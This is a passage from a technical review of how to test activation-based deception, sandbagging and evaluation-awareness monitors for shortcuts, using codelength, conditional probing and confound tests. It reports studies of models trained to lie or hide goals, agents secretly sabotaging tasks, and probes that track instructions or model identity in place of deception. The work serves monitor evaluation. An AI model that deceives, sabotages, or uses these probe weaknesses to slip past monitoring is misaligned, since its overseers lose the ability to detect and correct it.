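Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and training makes high-scoring text more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same pattern holds for this kind of training. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews with small markers added. The model received a high reward for writing a positive continuation when the target marker was present and a negative one when it was absent.

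The table gives their codelengths in bits. The last column is the s-only rate at which GPT-2 began to earn a high reward on new s-only prompts.

| Target | Shortcut | L(s) | L(t) | Ratio | s-only rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film", not "movie" | "A" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
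| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, before any hash sign | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | none |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | none |

Both the hypothesis and L(t) alone predict this order. The three tasks that required counter-evidence have the longest target codes, and the amount required rises with L(t). Six tasks are too few to tell whether comparing the target with the shortcut improves on the prediction from L(t) alone.

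Counter-evidence taught GPT-2 to ignore the shortcut on s-only prompts, but results on t-only prompts were mixed, and with most of the harder targets GPT-2 never learned the right behaviour. In the task with the hardest target, a high s-only rate caused a sharp drop in reward on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Similarly, adding long honest replies to a deception monitor's training data might reduce false alarms without teaching the monitor to catch short lies.

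Cruz and colleagues also repeated the number-sequence tasks with a small transformer and a vocabulary of ten digits. The four targets had the same order of difficulty, but the ratio for matching first and last digits was 0.29, compared with 0.001 in the earlier experiment. So a ratio from one model and data set can't be used as a threshold for another.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to current models, which are much larger than GPT-2. Better pretraining might make abstract features, such as intent to mislead, easier to extract, which would raise the ratio. It might also make shortcuts easier to extract, such as the presence of an instruction to lie. Researchers would have to measure both in the model they want to monitor.

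### When less reliance means a shorter code

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that a shortcut can have a shorter codelength in a model that relies on it less. Even if models tend to learn shortcuts that are easy to extract, then, a shortcut's codelength is not a reliable measure of how much a trained model relies on it.

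They studied *debiasing*, which trains a model to rely less on a known shortcut. In one common method, a weak model first learns the shortcut. The main model then trains on the same examples, but each example's loss gets the weight

(1 − p_b)^γ,

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01. If the weak model gives the correct label only 20%, the weight is 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut doesn't explain.

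Mendelson and Belinkov applied eight variants of debiasing to BERT on the sentence-implication task, then trained a linear probe on each frozen model to predict whether every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, which was the shortcut. The shortcut was easier to extract from the debiased models, with compression of 3.6 to 4.9, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model. Yet the debiased models relied less on the shortcut. On test sentences where overlap suggests the wrong answer, their accuracy was 53–75%, compared with 39% for the ordinary model. Within one method, raising γ also made the shortcut easier to extract.

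The absolute compressions are probably too high. An untrained BERT scored 1.4 on this and several other two-way tasks, in one case with a probe that was right only 56% of the time. A probe that weak couldn't compress balanced labels that much. The likely cause is mixed units. If the software measured the uniform code in bits and the online code with natural logarithms, a useless probe would score 1/0.693, or 1.44. Correcting for this would turn 3.2 into 2.2 and 4.9 into 3.4, but it wouldn't change the order of the models.

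On another data set for the same task, however, two of the seven debiased models had lower compression for overlap than the ordinary model. On a fact-checking data set, where the shortcut was the presence of negative words, compression rose only from 2.97 in the ordinary model to between 3.00 and 3.31 in the debiased models. In six of seven combinations of shortcut and data set, the shortcut tended to be easier to extract from models that improved more on the hard test data, but each correlation is based on only six to eight models.

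This doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured codelengths to predict what a model would learn from later training. Mendelson and Belinkov measured them in models that had already learned the task. Before training, a short code for a shortcut can be a sign that the model may come to rely on it, but in a trained model it doesn't show that the model uses the shortcut.

### Irrelevant and necessary shortcuts

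*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers an explanation for the debiasing result. Some shortcuts, such as the director's name in a film review, have nothing to do with the correct answer. Others are needed to find the answer but aren't enough on their own. For example, the word "not" doesn't by itself make a review negative, but a reader needs it to interpret "not good" correctly.

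Two probabilities describe the difference. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing the feature would change the label of an example that has both the feature and the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither. A director's name scores low on both. Negation and word overlap have high necessity but low sufficiency, so a good model should still represent them and combine them with the rest of the text.

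Joshi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large and the sentence-implication task. For an irrelevant shortcut, they added "!!" to a quarter of the examples and made 90% of those examples "neutral", meaning the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. They used word overlap as the necessary shortcut. They compared ordinary training with three ways to weaken the link between shortcut and label.

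| Training method | Overlap: compression | Overlap: probe accuracy | "!!": compression | "!!": probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 90.5% | 47.6 | 100.0% |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 91.5% | 10.2 | 97.7% |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 91.3% | 42.9 | 99.9% |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 88.3% | 48.5 | 100.0% |

Overlap stayed as easy to extract as before, or became easier. The punctuation became much harder to extract after balanced subsampling, which removes examples until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Compression fell by almost 80% while accuracy fell by 2.3 points, so codelength showed this change much more clearly than accuracy. The other two methods barely changed the compression for punctuation, and one raised it slightly. The results therefore clearly support the explanation for only one of the three methods.

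An artificial task gave cleaner results. When the shortcut was irrelevant, its compression fell as the researchers weakened its correlation with the label. When the label depended on the shortcut together with another feature, the shortcut's compression stayed high even when the shortcut alone was uncorrelated with the label.

Some features related to deception, such as a reply's length, are irrelevant to whether the reply is a lie. But a model needs to notice a contradiction between a reply and a tool's report to know that the reply is false. A good monitor might well read activations that represent this contradiction clearly, so a short code for the contradiction wouldn't be a reason to reject the monitor.

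### Codelength as a check on removal

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried to remove demographic information by training BERT on tasks such as sentiment classification, together with a "scrubber" network meant to make the information unrecoverable. A longer code should mean better removal.

On a set of tweets, shorter codes went with higher F1 scores for the probe. Training BERT for sentiment alone shortened the code for the writer's race from 243 to 176 kilobits and raised F1 from 74 to 82. With the scrubber, the code grew to 291 kilobits and F1 fell to 58, compared with 50 for guessing. On biographies, training BERT only to predict people's occupations lengthened the code for gender from 28 to 449 kilobits. Adding the scrubber lowered F1 from 62 to 57 but lengthened the code by less than one kilobit, so codelength alone would suggest that the scrubber had almost no effect.

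The biography codes are far longer than the uniform code of about 257 kilobits, so they mostly reflect the probe's overconfidence, and small differences between them mean little. To remove length from a monitor's input, a researcher would need to try several kinds of probe and confirm that their codes come close to the uniform code without exceeding it.

### Extractable features that the model doesn't use

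Models also encode information that is not useful for their training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence-implication models on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet a probe on one such model recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When training started from random word vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

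A follow-up experiment inserted the letter "c" at random into strings of letters, where it was irrelevant to the task. The probe still detected it well above chance. Models with smaller representations encoded it less, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which properties BERT uses by deleting them and measuring how well it still predicted words. Their method trains a linear probe for the property and then removes the direction it found. For a single direction w, each list of activations h becomes

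h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w,

which has no component along w. The procedure then trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats until a linear probe does little better than always guessing the commonest label. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%, on text where the word to be predicted was visible.

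| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

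BERT's word predictions clearly depend on parts of speech but not on where phrases start, although a probe can easily find those starts. Removing 738 random directions damages the predictions almost as much as removing dependency information, which shows why the random control matters. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property.

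Removal deletes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also delete correlated properties. The result can also depend on the setting. When the researchers masked the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. Joshi and colleagues used the same method on their two shortcuts. Removing information about word overlap badly hurt performance on the hardest examples, while removing information about the exclamation marks made little difference, as their distinction implies.

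Ravichander and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues measured accuracy, not codelength. Their objection also applies to codelength, which describes what a probe can learn from the activations rather than what the model uses. Mendelson and Belinkov's result is more direct evidence, because they found that codelength fell as models relied less on the shortcut.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also separated what a probe detects from what drives the output, using two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, they used an auxiliary network to break each model's computation into many sparse features. For each prompt, they traced which features raised a probe's score and which raised the probability of the next token. Then they deleted the features that appeared in only one of the two groups.

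In Gemma, deleting the features specific to a toxicity probe cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features specific to the output changed the next token every time but left the score at 101.8. This separation is partly a result of how the researchers chose the features, since each belonged to only one group. Deleting the features common to both groups reduced the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed the next token in 38% of cases.

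The separation was weaker for truthfulness, the property closest to deception. In Gemma, deleting the truth probe's own features lowered the probe's score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama, the same kind of deletion left the score unchanged. A truth probe may therefore read information that the model partly uses to choose its words, but the experiment measured only changes to the next token, and a lie usually spans several tokens.

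### Applying the comparison to a monitor

A researcher could compute the same ratio for an activation monitor by training a probe on frozen activations instead of retraining the model. To test length as a shortcut, the researcher would need long lies, long honest replies and short honest replies, say 256 of each. If separating long from short honest replies takes 60 bits and separating long lies from long honest replies takes 180, the ratio is 0.33. A probe trained on data where lies are usually longer would then probably learn length, unless the data contained many counterexamples. The researcher could also compute the ratio at every layer and look for one where deception is easier to learn relative to length.

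Researchers can also use the long honest replies to test a monitor's predictions. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses s-only examples like these, where a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. It counts how often the classifier still predicts the label associated with the cue, and tests whether this happens more often than when the cue is absent. This checks a finished monitor more directly than codelength does, because it measures what the monitor does. Codelength is more useful earlier, when the researcher is still choosing a layer or deciding how many counterexamples to collect.

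Both methods require someone to name the shortcut and label examples of it. An unnamed shortcut can make the ratio look reassuring. Suppose every lie in the data follows an instruction to lie, and no honest reply does. The probe can then separate long lies from long honest replies by detecting either the deception or the instruction, whichever is easier. If it detects the instruction, the code for "deception" might take only 40 bits, and the ratio would rise from 0.33 to 1.5. The researcher would conclude that deception is easier to learn than length, when the probe had only found a different shortcut.

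## Measuring what activations add to the visible text

Once researchers have identified a shortcut, they can give it to the probe as an input and measure how much adding the activations improves the predictions. In the invented data where every lie is longer than every honest reply, a probe that already has each reply's length gains almost nothing from the activations, however well they predict the labels on their own.

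### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this method for grammar in *Conditional probing*. Earlier studies often trained one probe on a representation and another on a simple baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, then subtracted one score from the other. This difference can be misleading when the two inputs are informative about different words. Suppose a representation encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words. Most words are unambiguous, so the baseline scores higher and the difference is negative, even though the representation contains information that the baseline lacks.

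Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. The baseline probe gets the baseline features b, with zeros in place of the activations. The combined probe gets b and the activations x side by side. If the score is the average loss in bits, the improvement estimates a conditional form of V-information, the information that a restricted family of probes V can use:

I_V(x → y | b) = H_V(y | b) − H_V(y | b, x).

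Subtracting two separate scores instead estimates H_V(y | b) − H_V(y | x). The conditional figure can't be smaller than this difference, because a combined probe can put zero weight on b, and it can't be negative, because the probe can put zero weight on x.

Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods on ELMo, using its context-free layer 0 as the baseline. For coarse parts of speech, layer 1 added 0.20 bits per word by subtraction and layer 2 added 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of layer 1's lead came from information that layer 0 already had. For grammatical dependencies, the gap between the layers narrowed from 0.18 bits to 0.13. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its word vectors, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word vectors fades.

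The same thing could happen with a monitor. A late layer might represent deception well but retain little information about length, and subtracting a length baseline's score would then understate what the layer adds.

### Conditional codelength

Hewitt and colleagues note that their method would also work with description length, but they don't derive that version. That version requires two online codes, computed with the same shuffles and block boundaries. The first uses probes trained on the baseline features alone and has length L(y | b). The second uses probes trained on the baseline features and the activations, and its length, L(y | b, x), is the *conditional codelength*. The activations save L(y | b) − L(y | b, x) bits.

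No probe in V has an expected loss below the family's minimum, so the average codelengths for n labels are

L(y | b) = n H_V(y | b) + R_b

L(y | b, x) = n H_V(y | b, x) + R_bx,

where R_b and R_bx are the extra bits that come from having to learn the probes from the labels. Subtracting gives

saving = n I_V(x → y | b) + R_b − R_bx.

Unlike conditional V-information, the saving can be negative. Adding 4,096 activations to a handful of text features gives the probe many more ways to overfit, which can make R_bx much larger than R_b. The saving can also be positive when the activations add no usable information, because R_b is large if the probe learns slowly from the text features. A team with few labels would still benefit from the activations, but the saving wouldn't show that they contain something the text doesn't.

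Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) used the same subtraction in *Rissanen Data Analysis* to study data sets rather than activations. They added a feature to a model's input and counted it as useful if the online code got shorter. They split the data into nine blocks, the first containing 64 examples, and averaged over five random seeds. On HotpotQA, a data set whose questions draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs, marking relevant paragraphs shortened the code, but for a pretrained model the benefit peaked partway along the learning curve and then shrank. Perez and colleagues think this partly explains why earlier studies, which looked only at final performance, found little benefit.

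They also describe a way to limit the damage from overfitting. For each block after the first, the sender uses whichever of M models gives the shortest code and sends log2 M extra bits to tell the receiver which one it was. If the candidates are the baseline probe and the combined probe, the choice takes 1 bit per block. With the five-block schedule from the earlier example, the conditional codelength could then exceed the baseline's by at most 4 bits.

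### An example with two data sets

Suppose a researcher has two data sets, each with 1,024 labeled replies, half honest and half deceptive. The text features are length and word counts. In the first set, deceptive replies tend to be longer than honest ones. In the second, the researcher has matched the honest and deceptive replies for length and wording.

| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
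| Text features alone (bits) | 195 | 1,010 |
| Activations alone (bits) | 190 | 258 |
| Both together (bits) | 188 | 260 |
| **Saving from activations (bits)** | **7** | **750** |
| Compression, activations alone | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Once the probe has the text features, adding the activations saves only 7 bits in the first set, compared with 750 in the second, even though the activations look better in the first set when judged by compression. A saving of 7 bits could easily be luck, so the researcher should calculate it separately for each shuffle and check how much it varies.

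The small saving in the first set doesn't show that the activations lack a representation of deception, because there was little left to save. The opening block takes 64 bits whatever the probe, so better predictions could remove only 131 bits from the text code in the first set, compared with 946 in the second. The activations removed 5% of the removable bits in the first set and 79% in the second.

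*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes a similar adjustment. The *floor* is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the target, the *ceiling* is how well the full input could predict it, and the *headroom* is the gap between them. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on data with more sampling noise. The gain from adding activations to the simple inputs fell from 0.58 to 0.31 of the variance, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations still recovered about 95% of the headroom, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the representation got worse.

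A researcher who gets a saving of 7 bits needs different data, with short lies and long honest replies, before deciding whether the monitor is any good.

### What belongs in the baseline

The saving depends on which text features the researcher includes in the baseline. Suppose every lie in the second data set follows a system prompt that tells the model to lie, and no honest reply does. Adding one yes-or-no feature for that instruction might cut the text code from 1,010 bits to about 80. The saving of 750 bits would vanish, although the activations had not changed. A baseline that omits such shortcuts inflates the saving, because the saving then includes information that was already available in the visible text.

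A text baseline can start with length and formatting, but it needs more than those. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares a probe (AUROC 0.816) with classifiers based on prompt length (0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598). It concludes that the probe learned meaningful features and wasn't just exploiting spurious correlations, but a comparison with two such crude features can't support that conclusion. Devbunova found that a standard probe labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as evaluations after they had been rewritten in a benchmark's format, so the baseline for this kind of monitor has to include the prompt template.

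The usual next step is a classifier based on word counts, typically with extra weight for rare words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tries single words, adjacent pairs, short character sequences and length, and uses the best as its baseline for a safety probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone reached AUROCs of 0.90–0.98 on data about toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The toxicity score fell from 0.904 to 0.836 when the classifier had 500 labels instead of about 5,000, so a word-count baseline can look weak just because labels are scarce.

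A question's topic can also reveal its label, so *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds each question's subject area to its text classifier. It treats a probe's accuracy as evidence of internal information only if the probe outperforms both that classifier and a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a separate language model produces to summarise a passage. It can capture tone and meaning that word counts miss. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether activations predict later events in a story, uses embeddings of 3,072 numbers to bring the text input closer in size to the activations. It also cuts off the text at the same character where it reads the activations. It still treats a better score from activations as an advantage over the particular text-reading methods it tested,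 not as proof that the text lacks the information.

Matching the cut-off is easy to get wrong. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a word-count classifier modestly before the model reasoned about its decision and substantially afterwards. But the classifier received only the prompt, so some of the probes' later advantage may come from words in the reasoning.

If a data set mixes transcripts from several models, the baseline should include which model wrote each one. Otherwise, a probe could learn to recognise text that the monitored model wrote itself, which would predict the label if most of the lies came from that model. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by adding transcripts from other models to the parts of their training data that contained a model's own output.

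The last feature is output uncertainty, which is the probability the model assigned to its own words, or how evenly it spread probability over the possible next words. This isn't visible text, but it requires much less access than activations do. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a related baseline. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of the admission and the denial. Across eight models trained to hide a goal, this baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for one of their most elaborate probes, so reading activations had no clear advantage over reading output probabilities in that test.

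### When the text reader is good at its job

A baseline can also be too strong. A capable language model can legitimately detect a lie by noticing that a reply contradicts a tool's report. Adding that model's verdict to the baseline excludes evidence of real deception from the measured saving, along with the shortcuts. In the second data set, the verdict might cut the text code from 1,010 bits to 270, and adding the activations might then save only 20 more. Reading the activations would hardly be worthwhile in that case, but the small saving wouldn't suggest that the probe relies on a shortcut.

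The baseline should depend on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher checking for shortcuts should use a baseline containing only features that nobody would accept as evidence of lying. A researcher deciding whether a monitor needs activations at all should use the best text monitor within the team's budget.

Activations may allow a shorter description length than even a strong text reader achieves, because they can hold the same information in a more usable form. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes the same argument about *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An ideal monitor of the reasoning can at best match an ideal monitor of the output, but a practical monitor of the reasoning can outperform a practical monitor of the output if the reasoning makes the relevant information more usable.

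### Activation monitors against text monitors

Published comparisons between activation monitors and text monitors use AUROC or detection rates rather than codelength. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) come closest to a conditional test in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They built a lie detector in stages, starting with the text, then adding a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, and then adding hidden layers one at a time. At each stage, they froze the earlier parts and trained only the new part and the weights that combine them all. They tested the detector on four language models' replies to simple true-or-false questions. Some of the system prompts told the model to deceive.

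Adding the first hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without hidden layers, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. With one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 after only 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000. Their figures imply that the hidden layer's advantage shrank from about 0.19 with 100 transcripts to 0.08 with 3,000. Much of the benefit of activations was therefore faster learning. Codelength would capture this benefit, but a single score at the largest training size would understate it.

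However, the text baseline in this comparison was weak. It received only compressed word counts of the question and reply, without the system prompt. The activations came from a run that included the system prompt, so they could have carried the instruction to deceive, as Goyal and colleagues partly acknowledge. A language model that checked the facts could also label nearly all of these replies without any activations, because the data set counts a reply as a lie exactly when it gets a simple fact wrong, such as calling Bishkek a type of cuisine.

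Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) studied the gain from access to a model's internals (white-box access) in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. Goyal and colleagues summarise the result as deception probes weakly outperforming black-box monitors, which lack this access. A high AUROC for the probe alone would suggest a much larger advantage.

Results are mixed when the text monitors are stronger. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on conversations that could lead to significant harm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The paper also tested sending the cases with the probe's least certain scores to a text monitor and averaging the two scores. This generally worked better than either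 monitor alone, even when the text monitor was the weaker of the two.

McKenzie and colleagues take this as a sign that probes and text monitors capture complementary information. They may be right, but averaging can also cancel out errors in two noisy readings of the same information. GPT-4o also assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text contained everything a strong enough reader would need to predict them.

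Hollinsworth and colleagues got a better result for probes on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On the BashArena benchmark, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was larger at strict thresholds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. But the text monitors weren't given the agent's system prompt either. An agent's activations normally reflect everything in its context, so part of the probes' advantage may also come from the prompt.

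Text monitors can easily outperform activation probes when they have access to the model's reasoning. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. A language model that read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, while two activation probes scored 0.52 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the text monitor, because they kept only transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They did this to confirm that the model was lying.

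### A baseline that nearly matched the probe

The most careful comparison with output uncertainty comes from a monitor for sensitivity to irrelevant details, not deception. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B physics problems that included an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They wrote four versions of each problem that differed only in this detail, and used algebra software to check that the correct answer stayed the same. A problem counted as "sensitive" if changing the detail cut the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. The monitor had to predict this from the model's activations before the model answered.

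The probe's AUROC was 0.760 on 135 problems, 70 of them sensitive. That is a large gain over the usual baseline, a classifier based on the words in the prompt, which scored 0.651. A classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is, scored 0.727. Mishra and colleagues compared the probe with the entropy classifier on the same random resamples of the problems. The difference was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't establish that the probe is better. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the entropy classifier missed fewer sensitive problems than the probe (64% against 71%).

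They also ran what amounts to a conditional probe, adding the activations to a model that combined nine measurements, including entropy and prompt length. This raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval that just included zero (−0.001 to 0.137). The gain may overstate what the activations add, because the nine-measurement baseline did worse than the entropy classifier alone, which scored 0.727. With only 135 problems, the extra measurements may have caused overfitting. Measured against the entropy classifier, the gain would be 0.045.

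## Confound tests on deception, sandbagging and evaluation-awareness monitors

No published study appears to have computed a codelength for a deception, sandbagging or evaluation-awareness monitor. Researchers still use the measure for other purposes. Sun and colleagues applied it to explanations of language models' answers, and *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used it to measure how well models represent the sound features of words. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reviews the literature on control tasks and description length and says that researchers have not applied its standards to evaluation-awareness probes.

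The tests researchers have run on safety monitors are *confound tests*. A confound is a feature that varies with the label, so a probe can use it as a shortcut. A confound test separates the feature from the label and checks which one the monitor follows. Researchers report the results as accuracy, recall or AUROC, so any statement about how many bits it would have taken to encode the labels is an inference from those scores.

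### Deception probes that follow instructions

According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out strategic deception. One of their training sets paired only true scientific facts with opposite instructions. Its transcripts labelled deceptive therefore contain no lies, and the label records only which instruction preceded the statement.

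Such labels would almost certainly have a very short code. A linear probe that compares the two transcripts in a pair only has to find the direction in which the instructions differ, and a few pairs should be enough for that. If the first 8 pairs took 8 bits and the later ones averaged 0.04 bits each, 512 pairs would take about 28 bits, a compression ratio of about 18. The conditional codelength would reveal the problem, because a probe that already has the instruction as a text feature can predict every label, so adding the activations can't shorten the code.

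von Klinski and colleagues retrained this probe on Llama 3.3 70B and came across a sign of how easy the instruction is to read. Their usual rule for choosing a layer would have picked layer 4, which is very early. To give the probe a better chance, they used layer 22, which did best on separate role-play data. Codelength might have separated layers that tied on AUROC, but it would have ranked them by how quickly a probe learns to read the instruction.

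They then tested probes from earlier work on 8,916 replies by three language models. For each question, one reply came from the ordinary assistant and the other from a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. At first, each reply appeared after the prompt that produced it, so a probe could identify the label from the prompt alone. In a stricter version, both replies appeared after the persona's prompt.

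Three further data sets set the truth against a suspected confound:

- **Compliance.** The model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, (13), breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, [11], obeys it.
- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrong answers to earlier questions and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer the more probable continuation.
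- **Persona belief.** The system prompt gives a character a private false belief without telling the model to express it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, a probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
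| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with forced wrong answers (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

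The instruction-trained probe dropped from 0.862 to 0.438 when the prompt no longer identified the label. Compliance was harder still, with every earlier probe but one scoring below chance. The exception had also ranked most of the persona replies backwards.

The probe in the fifth row was trained on data from which its developers had already removed a confound. Each truthful reply and its dishonest partner follow the same system prompt, so the prompt can't predict the label. But the truthful reply is the one that repeats what the prompt said, and the probe seems to have learned something close to agreement with the prompt. Its training set was also by far the largest, with 129,776 replies. That fits the crossover formula, in which more data of the same kind doesn't help when the shortcut gives the right label for every example.

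The persona results depend on a debatable label. von Klinski and colleagues count a reply in a flat-earther persona as a lie because the model gives the opposite answer as an ordinary assistant. But Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, in which case the reply might be better described as honest. The compliance test avoids this problem, since a request for square brackets should not change what the model believes about arithmetic.

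The probe in the last row is an ordinary linear classifier, and its advantage comes mostly from its training data. In a third of the examples, the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, so the true answer disobeys the instruction. A rule based on compliance is right only two times out of three, so encoding the labels with it takes at least 0.92 bits per label. With the invented figures from the crossover example (100 bits to describe the shortcut, 600 bits to describe the robust rule, and 0.05 bits per label when using the robust rule), the robust rule would give the shorter total code after about 575 labels.

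Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data around the confounds they tested, so perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. The score of 0.976 on shared persona prompts is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. There are probably more confounds to find, since on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

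### When two labels always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* tests the extreme case, in which the true answer and the prescribed answer are identical throughout the training data. The prompt gives the model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally, so the two answers agree, and report the opposite to a rival.

The researcher trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival on every test trial. A truth probe that had trained only on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A reader could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. But a probe that trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still there. (The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may be reading a retained copy.)

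The labels alone explain why the score was so far below chance. On rival trials the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so for any fixed probe

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is a nearly perfect probe for the prescribed answer.

Codelength could reveal the ambiguity only if the data included rival trials, and then the order of the trials would matter. If the sender transmits all the ally trials first, a probe that follows the prescribed answer will be confidently wrong about the truth when the rival trials begin. If it assigns the correct label a probability of 1%, each rival trial takes 6.6 bits to encode until the probe is next retrained. Shuffling would spread the rival trials over every block and hide this jump in codelength.

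The same work gives an empirical example of two probes that no score on the compliant data would have distinguished. Using one system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, the researcher trained a new probe on ally trials and also applied an older probe trained under a different prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the old one 0.986.

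### Sandbagging detectors that recognise the author or the prompt

A detector can also learn which model wrote a text. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested sandbagging detectors that read text embeddings instead of activations. In an evaluation that mixed several models, the detector caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% interval 82–94%). When the comparison was within a single model, it caught 2% (0–8%). Similar probes also separated one model's honest text from another's very accurately, with no deception to detect.

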